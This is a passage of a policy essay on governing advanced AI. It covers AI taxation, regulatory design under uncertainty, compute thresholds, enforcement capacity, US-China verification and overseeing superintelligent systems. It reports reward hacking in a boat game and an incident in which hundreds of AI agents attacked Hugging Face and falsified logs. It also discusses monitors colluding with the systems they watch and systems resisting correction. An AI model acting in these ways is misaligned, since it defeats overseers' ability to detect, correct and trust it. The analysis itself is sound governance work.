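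Sanders's bill tries to stop companies from leaving the United States. If a foreign company bought an American AI developer but the same shareholders still owned most of the combined company, US law would usually still treat it as American. These rules would do little about a company founded abroad, and the Treasury would find it hard to make such a company hand over shares.

Consumption taxes are much harder to escape by moving, because they depend on where the customer lives. Countries without frontier developers can also use them. Britain or Kenya could tax AI subscriptions sold to its residents, but could not take half of OpenAI. Sanders justifies his levy on the grounds that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity. If so, people outside the United States also have a claim, but his bill gives them nothing.

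Consumers can avoid a tax on AI services by running a free model on their own computers, because then there is no sale to tax. Casar's bill would charge a company that used such a model to reduce its workforce costs, but the tax authorities would have to show that it had done so. A broad consumption tax is harder to avoid this way, because people who saved money by using free AI would pay tax when they spent the savings on something else.

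Public ownership creates a conflict of interest. Norway has done a good deal for the environment at home, but Prospect notes that its government still issues licences to drill for oil in the Arctic. If the US government owned half the AI industry, a law that slowed development and halved the companies' value could cut each American's payment from that stake from $1,000 to $500. Voters might then oppose safety rules they would otherwise support. Prospect suggests that Altman may see giving up 5% of OpenAI as a small concession in return for protection against regulation.

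Sanders has partly anticipated this. His bill requires the commissioners to pursue public safety even at the expense of profit, forbids them to own shares in AI companies, and bans bailouts from the fund. But Congress would still write the safety laws, and its members would hear from constituents who wanted their payments. A government that relied heavily on taxing AI profits would have much the same problem. A broad consumption tax would give it less reason to favour AI companies over other businesses.

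### What makes sense before large job losses

Unemployment in the United States is still low, so governments have time to choose. In a shorter article for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood argue that some reforms make sense as AI starts to displace workers, but others would be counterproductive until AI is far more autonomous.

Improving consumption taxes belongs in the first group. Governments could apply existing sales taxes and VAT to consumer AI services and reduce evasion. The United States has no federal VAT, and setting one up would take years. It could build the system for collecting one now and keep the rate low or at zero until labour's share of income fell below a stated level. Poor people spend more of what they earn, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of their income than of richer people's. Any increase should therefore come with payments or tax credits for them.

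The United States could also stop subsidising investment in AI through the tax code. Companies can often write off equipment faster than it wears out and deduct the interest on loans used to buy it. Korinek and Lockwood note that this combination can push the effective tax rate on a new investment below zero. Ending the interest deduction while keeping the fast write-off would move the system closer to a cash-flow tax on economic rent. It would raise money from debt-financed data centres without penalising investment that would be worthwhile without a subsidy.

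A modest public stake in AI companies is also worth considering now, because it would insure against AI replacing most workers only if the government acquired it before that happened. The government could accept shares as gifts or buy them at market prices. If it bought $100 billion of shares and their value halved, taxpayers would lose $50 billion, a tolerable price for that insurance. If their value grew tenfold because AI had replaced most workers, the stake would be worth $1 trillion. Holding the shares in an independent fund without voting rights would reduce but not eliminate the conflict of interest. It would also give up the control that Sanders wants, but governments could exercise that control more directly through safety laws.

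Broad taxes on computing and robots should wait, and so should any levy that takes half of every successful company. A large universal basic income should also wait, because the present tax system could not easily fund it. Paying each person $12,000 a year would cost about $4 trillion, or a third of everything US workers earned in 2024.

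## Designing rules when nobody can predict the technology

A government can write a rule for a future it cannot predict by setting up a VAT now and keeping the rate near zero until labour's share of income falls. AI safety rules need the same kind of design, but they are harder to write because nobody can measure the danger of a new model nearly as well as statisticians can measure wages.

### The Collingridge dilemma

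David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming", as quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", according to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026).

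AI may have moved from one side of the dilemma to the other in a decade. In 2016, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation". In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) replied that governments were already making AI policy through research funding, patents and liability law, and that policy can matter most in a technology's early stages. Ten years later, Google DeepMind supported a call for the whole industry to slow down.

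*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct. For example, an agency can easily withdraw a licence condition that turns out to be pointless.

Regulators have also done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes what regulators know from what they can control. Nuclear power stations can fail in ways too complex to calculate fully. But there are few of them, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules, so engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have struggled more when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people used the technology, or when one name covered many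 different things. The article gives AI as an example of the last.

Training a frontier model resembles running a nuclear power station, since only a few companies can do it and they need large data centres. Once the model is released to the public, its effects depend on how millions of people use it. So a government has the most control before release, which is also when it knows least about what the model will do.

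### Predict, then act

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by listing threats, scoring each by its likelihood and harm, and focusing on those with the highest scores. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, UK officials rated pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put its likelihood at 3% a year and its reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives a score of 22,500 deaths a year. The 2019 assessment assumed 200 deaths from a new infectious disease other than influenza, so even if such a disease had been certain to arrive every year, it would have scored less than a hundredth as high.

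The ranking was defensible, and Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, agrees that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic risk. But the planning was poor. Officials assumed that influenza could stand for every pandemic, and based their other scenario on the far smaller SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Their expert advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak of that kind. Officials also planned to cope with mass illness instead of preventing it, so they had no testing, tracing and isolation system that they could expand quickly. When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

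Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff could not realistically have prepared for several pandemic scenarios. Hallett replies that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases. Hammond is right that separate plans are expensive, but a contact-tracing system would have been useful against SARS, MERS and Covid-19, and planners could have built it without knowing which disease was coming.

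Planners who "monitor and adapt" choose measures they can build on later, and agree in advance what would make them change the plan. A city that doesn't know how fast the sea will rise might raise its dyke by half a metre, buy the land for a bigger one, and agree to start building when the water reaches a certain level. US defence planners, bank supervisors and the Dutch flood authorities all use methods like this.

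In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts simulate a proposed policy in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it does tolerably well in most of them. They don't need to agree on which future is most likely.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, recommends using AI forecasts to prepare for possible outcomes without first agreeing on their probability, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. When a large survey of AI researchers was repeated after a year, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task had moved 13 years closer. A plan built around the earlier median would have been badly out of date by then.

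### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose a minister has to choose between waiting, licensing and prohibition, and thinks AI progress could be slow, fast and safe, or fast and dangerous. The table gives an invented loss for each combination of policy and future. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that future.

| Policy | Slow | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
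|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 100 (90) | 90 |
| License | 10 (10) | 20 (20) | 40 (30) | 30 |
| Prohibit | 25 (25) | 60 (60) | 10 (0) | 60 |

If AI turns out to be fast and dangerous, prohibition is the best policy, with a loss of 10. A minister who waited would lose 100, so her regret would be 90. Under a rule called minimax regret, she would choose licensing, because its largest possible regret is smaller than that of any other policy.

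She might choose differently if she trusted her probabilities. If the dangerous future has a 1% chance, waiting has an expected loss of 1 and licensing at least 10. If it has an 80% chance, waiting has an expected loss of 80, licensing about 35 and prohibition no more than 20. If she splits the remaining probability equally between the other two futures, licensing has the lowest expected loss only when the chance of danger is between 20% and about 48%. Minimax regret therefore suits a minister who has no idea of the odds. If she had good evidence that the chance was 1%, using minimax regret would mean ignoring it.

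People can also disagree about the losses. Someone who thinks a licensed company could easily lose control of a superintelligence might raise licensing's loss in the dangerous future from 40 to 80. Licensing's largest regret would then be 70, and the minister should choose prohibition. Someone who expects society to withstand most attacks might cut waiting's loss in that future from 100 to 30. Waiting would then be the best choice, with a largest regret of only 20. Someone who considers the dangerous future impossible would delete that future's column, which would leave waiting with no regret.

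The method replaces an argument about probabilities with one about losses, and people who disagree about probabilities will often disagree about losses too. It is still useful because they can see which number they disagree about and look for evidence on it.

### Preparing for many futures at once

A government can also ask which abilities it would need in many different crises, whatever overall policy it chooses. Defence and emergency planners call this capability-based planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies it to AI.

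They consider four kinds of crisis: people losing control of AI, a few people using it to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three either-or questions, called axes, and looked for scenarios to match all eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. The axes are meant to stop planners from collecting variations on their biggest current worry. For example, of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning, 12 were about terrorism.

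A capability in this method is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. For each scenario, raters put each capability through three pass-or-fail tests, called gates: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects each from 1 to 3.

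A government then chooses a decision rule. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed, at least partly effective, and free of severe side effects. Despite its name, it does not calculate regrets. Other rules count only capabilities with no substitute, only those whose only downside is the money and effort they require, or only scenarios that threaten human survival.

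Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only effects that change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions had such an effect in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model had one in 32%, the most of any capability. Containment can stop a crisis, though it matters in fewer crises than coordination, which helps a little in most.

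Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable, a government could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept. But the rules agree in part because all except the decisive-effects rule count capabilities that are only partly effective, which gives broad ones like mobilising institutions an advantage.

The results are also very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. It holds the specific ranking "lightly". Its scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one, and a different team would have chosen different axes. The team also chose to weight every scenario equally, so adding five more cyberattacks to the library would make cyber defences look more important.

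In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, a finding that would matter a great deal if better studies confirmed it. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole response would have only a 28% chance of working (0.9¹²). A government that built half of them might therefore gain very little. The paper recommends starting with cheap steps, such as naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking whether officials have working relationships with the companies and allies they would need.

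### Rules that drift from their purpose

Most laws regulate something easy to observe instead of what legislators care about. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to enforce than an order to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) examines what happens when such a proxy stops matching the law's purpose. The paper takes the word "misspecification" from AI research. For example, OpenAI researchers once rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to try to win the race. Instead, it scored more points by driving in circles and collecting bonuses.

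Governments have written rules for technology too narrowly or too broadly before. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never technically in orbit. In 2011 Nevada defined self-driving cars so broadly that its rules covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law.

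A law can also be too broad and too narrow at once. Until courts narrowed it, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, read literally, made it a crime to share a password with a spouse. But the Act may not cover AI agents that break into a company's computers without anyone intending it.

Computing thresholds are especially likely to become outdated. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, it raised the limit in six steps, reaching 85 billion in 2000, about 436 times the original. By then anyone could exceed any limit by linking cheap computers together, yet the government kept this measure in the rules until 2006.

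President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million when a government sets such a threshold. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a company could match a model trained at the threshold three years later with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 4% of the threshold. If the price of computing also halved every two years, training the new model would cost about $1.3 million, and the price of 10²⁶ operations would have fallen to about $35 million. The rule would miss cheap models as capable as those it was written to cover, while more companies could afford to train models above the threshold.

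The purpose of the threshold determines whether an agency should raise or lower it. An agency that wants to cover only the leading companies has to raise the threshold as they use more computing, but one that wants to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to lower it as methods improve. Winter and Bullock recommend writing the purpose into the law so that officials and judges don't treat the threshold as an end in itself.

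One large advantage of computing thresholds is that a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It therefore makes sense for regulators to use computing thresholds to decide which companies to inspect, and to use the inspection results to decide what those companies may do.

Ability tests become less reliable too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that measures get worse once people optimise for them, and that replacing each failed test with a better one doesn't address the wider pattern. It says oversight bodies should be able to notice when their own instruments are failing. For example, a regulator could compare test results with incident reports and investigate when models that passed keep causing incidents.

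### Keeping rules up to date

A legislature can slow the drift by stating a law's purpose and letting an agency set the definition. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the modified versions there. A year later, the department announced a rule covering those chips, and the rule took effect in less than a week. A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect.

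Delegation gives officials more power, and a company's product could become illegal within days. Delegation is also open to challenge in court, especially since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A legislature that wants an agency to set the threshold should therefore say so explicitly in the law.

Legislatures can also require regular reviews. Winter and Bullock note that US agencies often treat these as a formality, but that they work well in some other countries. A sunset clause has more force because it ends the law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. For example, the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on assault weapons in 1994 and let it lapse in 2004.

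A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This is a good safeguard for emergency powers, which governments may be reluctant to give up. It is riskier for a protection against catastrophe, since opponents could end the law just by delaying a vote. A legislature could therefore let a power to suspend models expire after two years but keep the duty to report incidents in force. AI could still change a lot in those two years. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold before the power came up for renewal.

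### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment sets out what should happen if AI reaches a certain capability, so the people who write it don't have to predict when that will be. Policy can then adapt to events without waiting for a new law. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that governments should reassess their plans when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also suggest matching the evidence to the decision, so safety rules should respond to what AI can do, but help for workers can wait until jobs and wages change.

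A tripwire has to leave enough time to act. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the safeguard takes a year to build. If task length doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so work has to begin when AI reaches 20 hours. If it doubles every seven months, work can wait until about 49 hours. METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026. The danger level is invented, but the example shows that a tripwire may have to be set far below it, when many people will still see no reason to act.

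Companies' existing commitments also leave out much of what a government would have to do. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a company's threshold triggers only the company's own measures. Thresholds vary between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Reporting laws such as California's rely on the recipient being able to find the cause and contain the damage. A complete commitment would also specify how to test whether the condition has been met and which agency must then act.

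### Precaution

The precautionary principle is an older approach to the same uncertainty. Governments endorsed a weak form of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, agreeing that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Almost everyone in the AI debate could accept that. A stronger form forbids an activity until its supporters prove it safe, which is close to what the prohibitionists want.

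*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects the widely held view that fast technological change demands equally fast lawmaking. It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned that lawmakers who act out of fear can make dangerous mistakes. Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids every serious risk, is that there are usually risks on every side. A ban on medical AI might prevent accidents but also leave people to die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, so the principle would forbid both allowing the technology and banning it.

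Winter and Bullock add that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it applies when nobody understands the danger. This is part of their case for building regulatory capacity first. By contrast, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that oversight cover risks nobody has yet observed. It left open whether those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but argued that if they are, inaction would be extremely harmful.

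Sunstein's objection is weaker when one possible loss is far larger than the others. Under a precise version of precaution, the minister would choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. In the table, the worst losses are 100 for waiting, 40 for licensing and 60 for prohibition, so she would license. If the dangerous future meant extinction and its losses were 1,000 for waiting and 400 for licensing, she would prohibit. Her choice then depends on whether extinction is a realistic possibility or a merely imagined one, and she cannot determine that from precaution alone.

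### Values, thresholds and time

Officials who use these methods still have to decide what matters most. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept identical forecasts may choose different policies, for example because one cares more about security and the other about innovation. Voters and their representatives should decide how many years of medical progress to give up for a small cut in the risk of extinction. An analyst who enters a number for that trade-off in a table makes the decision for them, perhaps without anyone noticing.

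Better methods also won't make people agree on whether an AI has crossed a threshold, as the dispute between METR and Anthropic showed. A government can settle such disputes by appointing someone to decide, but the losing side may think the decision was political, and a rival country has no reason to accept it.

Lack of time is the biggest obstacle. The analysis need not take long. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means rating 1,820 pairs. If three experts each spent an hour on every pair, the work would take 5,460 hours, or about three months for a team of 12. Hiring inspectors, passing laws and building secure ways to shut down a model would take much longer. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend may come too late if AI matches people at most economically valuable work within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect. A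 government would then have to improvise. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, only one of the 13 capabilities seemed easy to improvise.

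## Whether governments could enforce their rules

To enforce its rules for AI, however well designed, a government has to notice when someone may be breaking them, understand what is happening, decide what to do in time, and have the means to do it. This applies even to a government that leaves most enforcement to the courts. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital can't sue until someone finds out whose agent it was.

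A government can be good at most of these tasks and still usually fail. In an invented example, a government has a 90% chance of noticing a forbidden project, a 50% chance of then understanding it, a 50% chance of then deciding in time, and a 90% chance of then being able to stop it. It would stop about 20% of forbidden projects. Noticing every project would raise that only to about 23%, but a 90% chance of understanding would raise it to about 36%.

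### What a government can see

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily. That is true of the data centres used for the largest training runs, but some proposals would also forbid much smaller runs. The figures in the table are for 100 days of training on Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip is assumed to perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and to use 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

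| Operations in the training run | Chips | Power | American homes using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 160 megawatts | 135,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 16 megawatts | 13,500 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 1.6 megawatts | 1,350 |
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 0.16 megawatts | 135 |

The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems above 10²⁵ operations, and MIRI would forbid new models above 10²⁴. Governments could hardly distinguish a run of either size from ordinary business computing by satellite. To enforce these limits, they would have to track the chips, starting at the few factories that make them.

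Tracking chips does not show who uses them. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. American sales records will also cover a smaller share of China's chips as China makes more of its own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, while they try to build their own supply. He thinks they are probably many years behind.

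Even a well-guarded list of chips and buildings would not show how far a company had automated its research. Fist and colleagues want companies to share five kinds of information: the science behind AI progress, AI's ability to do particular research tasks, the company's own progress towards automation, its risk management and incidents, and the values it trains its models to follow. The law requires companies to disclose very little of this, and the proposal would make disclosure compulsory mainly for risk management, incidents and values. An inspector enforcing a cap on recursive self-improvement would also need to know how much of a company's research was automated.

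Two bills in Congress would partly fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would make companies send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on an unreleased model if the model showed, without being prompted, that it could materially speed up AI research.

### How long a rule on a few companies lasts

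A government can watch a handful of frontier developers closely, but other developers catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the best open-weight model can do tasks about half as long as the best frontier model. So a regulator that restricts a model with dangerous hacking skills to vetted users should expect anyone to be able to download a similar model about four months later.

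That is long enough for some rules, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. It is too short for the AI Futures Project's rule, which would allow only models at least nine months old to do AI research. A company that obeyed that rule would be using models about five months behind those that a company outside the law's reach could download for free.

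The four-month figure may understate the lead, because frontier developers keep stronger models in-house. Followers would also have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Still, a rule that covers only the leaders gives a government limited time, and a government that wants more has to extend the rule to the developers behind them.

### Whether officials understand what they see

Britain and the United States both have government institutes that test frontier models. In 2023 the UK government put £100 million into the taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The US Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute now called CAISI. Both institutes have tested models before release, but only because developers agreed.

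Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants much stricter rules, says Congress should now fund CAISI properly, perhaps through a defence or spending bill that the president would find hard to veto. The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI have 184 staff, which would still be a small team. MIRI estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers, or about 27 for each of those 184 staff.

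Wiblin also thinks it is entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, which would give it fuller access to them than the US government has. He offers no proof, but the comparison is plausible because the US government mostly sees what companies choose to show it. He suggests that Congress require company staff to testify under oath, including about which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training and how much computing power they are using. A government would need this information to enforce even a crude limit on computing power.

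More staff and better access would not solve the scientific problem. A much larger team using the same methods as GPT-6 Astra's outside testers probably could not have told whether the model was safe either.

### Deciding and stopping in time

Some governments act within days, but others take years.

| What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 3 days |
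| OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days from the start of the attack |
| The US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 | 3 days from its release |
| The department's November rule on chip shipments took effect | 3 days from its announcement |
| OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra | Less than 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act takes effect | About 18 months from the legislature's vote |
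| The European Commission gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | More than 5 years from its proposal |

Only the Commerce Department's two orders kept up with the companies. But an order can take effect quickly even when officials have spent a long time deciding on it. Bessent had complained about the department's delays in restricting exports of some Nvidia chips, HeadTopics reports, and Trump said he didn't want to insult China just before visiting.

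Passing a law through Congress requires persuading more people. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. From January, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, according to Wiblin. If they all supported an AI bill, they would still need four Republican senators to pass it, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override Trump's veto. Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are achievable, but that overriding a veto would probably take another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face attack.

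Court challenges can take years, though a judge can suspend an order within days. California's proposed shutdown orders would at least take effect before any hearing.

A shutdown order could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack was over before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. To prevent incidents like this, regulators have to check a company's containment before a test begins. A shutdown order also works only on computers its recipient controls, and a government may have no authority over the company. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Australian officials could investigate and protest, but they could not order a data centre in the United States to shut down.

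### What rival states can check

A state can already find a rival's largest data centres in satellite images, estimate how much power they use, and use sales records to estimate how many imported chips they contain. Inspectors with permission to enter could count the chips. Nobody has a proven way to show a distrustful rival what those chips are computing, and Fist and colleagues list such a method among the technologies governments should help develop.

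The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of how it got from each snapshot to the next. The inspectors would repeat some of these steps to see whether they got the same result. They would not have to repeat many steps. If a developer had falsified 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false step about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the training run had 10,000 steps, checking 300 would take only 3% of the original computing power.

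The method requires chips that their owner cannot tamper with, and a way for inspectors to use the model and its training data without learning the developer's secrets. It also needs some tolerance for error, because repeating a step on different machines rarely gives exactly the same numbers. It would not detect a training run on chips the inspectors did not know about.

The United States and China have not agreed to any checks like these. Their talks began in September 2026, when Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first dialogue was part of that month's trade talks. By 26 September the two governments had agreed to continue the dialogue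 and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The channel still lacks most of what it would need to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. He thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

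If an attack like the one on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese target, it would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Even if it had met the threshold, the US government could hardly have explained the attack before OpenAI could. The channel could be most useful for telling a rival that an attack was an accident. But a state that had attacked deliberately could say the same thing, so the rival would need a way to check.

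Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest step towards verification, since two states can't check each other's compliance with a safety standard until they agree on how to measure it.

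After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because a commander who approved every recommendation from a machine without thinking would seem to comply.

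UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. Neither government seems to have announced a result. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Authority over a more capable system

With enough staff and access, officials might learn to understand the models of 2026, but they might not be able to understand a superintelligence however many people they hired. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He calls this cognitive comparability and asks what happens without it.

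Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over one task, such as checking that states obey a treaty. People can override or dissolve it, and they must regularly renew its mandate. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Although this AI governs people, they have the same problem as a regulator governing a superintelligent AI, because they have to oversee something more capable than themselves.

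He sets six conditions for such authority, and thinks that failing any one of them makes a proposal inadequate.

| Condition | What it requires | Why the superintelligence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Existing political theory has no answer |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does, so they don't depend on its goodwill | Existing political theory has no answer |
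| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Poor institutional design, which people might improve |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it fails | Poor institutional design, which people might improve |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and face sanctions | Technical limits, which research might remove |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Technical limits, which research might remove |

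On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw it all. Wisconsin's Supreme Court faced the first problem in 2016, when it let judges use a secret commercial formula for predicting reoffending but required warnings about its limits. Disclosing the formula would have solved that problem because people could have understood it, but disclosure would not help with a superintelligence whose reasoning no human could follow.

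Corrigibility is a problem because the system has to accept constraints that it could overcome. If it accepted them because it shared people's values, someone would already have solved alignment. Nobody has shown how engineers could make it impossible for such a capable system to resist, and a system too weak to resist would not be the kind Rost is asking about. He leaves open the possibility that a capable system would accept correction because it had concluded for itself that keeping people's trust helped it govern well.

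His most useful point is that safeguards that normally fail separately could fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. With a superintelligence, these checks all depend on the same ability to judge how well the superintelligence is doing. Three checks that each miss 20% of serious faults would all miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time if they were independent, but could all miss it 20% of the time if they relied on the same faulty judgment.

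A critic could object that an incomprehensible ruler was bound to fail Rost's conditions because he takes them from democratic theory. Rost reasonably replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions. But his definition of the problem is also somewhat circular. He calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail almost by definition. A government would want to know when it was approaching that point, and Rost offers no way to measure this.

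He may also underrate how often people can check work that they could not do themselves. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying the proposed factors. Public policy is usually harder to check, because its effects can take years to appear and have many causes. Rost himself suggests limiting a superintelligence's authority to fields where people can judge the results.

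### Using AI to oversee AI

Rost considers only a single superintelligence but acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better. Regulators could also use a thoroughly tested weaker model to watch a stronger one. Rost cites research in which weaker supervisors could partly oversee stronger models.

For this to work, the agency needs a capable model that the company under inspection does not control. The short open-weight lag helps because officials can download a recent model and study it on their own computers. But many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American officials might not trust them.

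Governments would need evidence that any AI monitor was honest. They could get it by testing a monitor weak enough for people to check its answers, but such a monitor may miss what a much stronger system is doing. If the monitor is as capable as the system it watches, officials again have to judge something they may not understand.

Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If every monitor missed the same 5% of dangerous actions, adding more would not catch them. Monitors might also cooperate with the systems they were supposed to watch. VOA reports that in the Hugging Face attack, nearly 700 agents worked together and tried to conceal what they were doing by falsifying logs. A monitor that relied on those logs might have missed it.

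Officials also have to decide in advance what to do when a monitor raises an alarm that no person can confirm. False alarms could be very expensive if officials shut the system down every time, but if they always wait for confirmation, the monitor will be of little use against dangers that only it can detect.

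## What earlier technologies show about expert influence

Officials who have to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm that nobody can confirm will need expert advice, but they may not follow it. Sceptics say that governments respond to organised interests, crises and foreign rivals, and that expert proposals are mostly used to justify decisions made for those reasons. On this view, a minister who has decided to act commissions a report from experts who agree with her, and would have chosen other experts if these had recommended something else.

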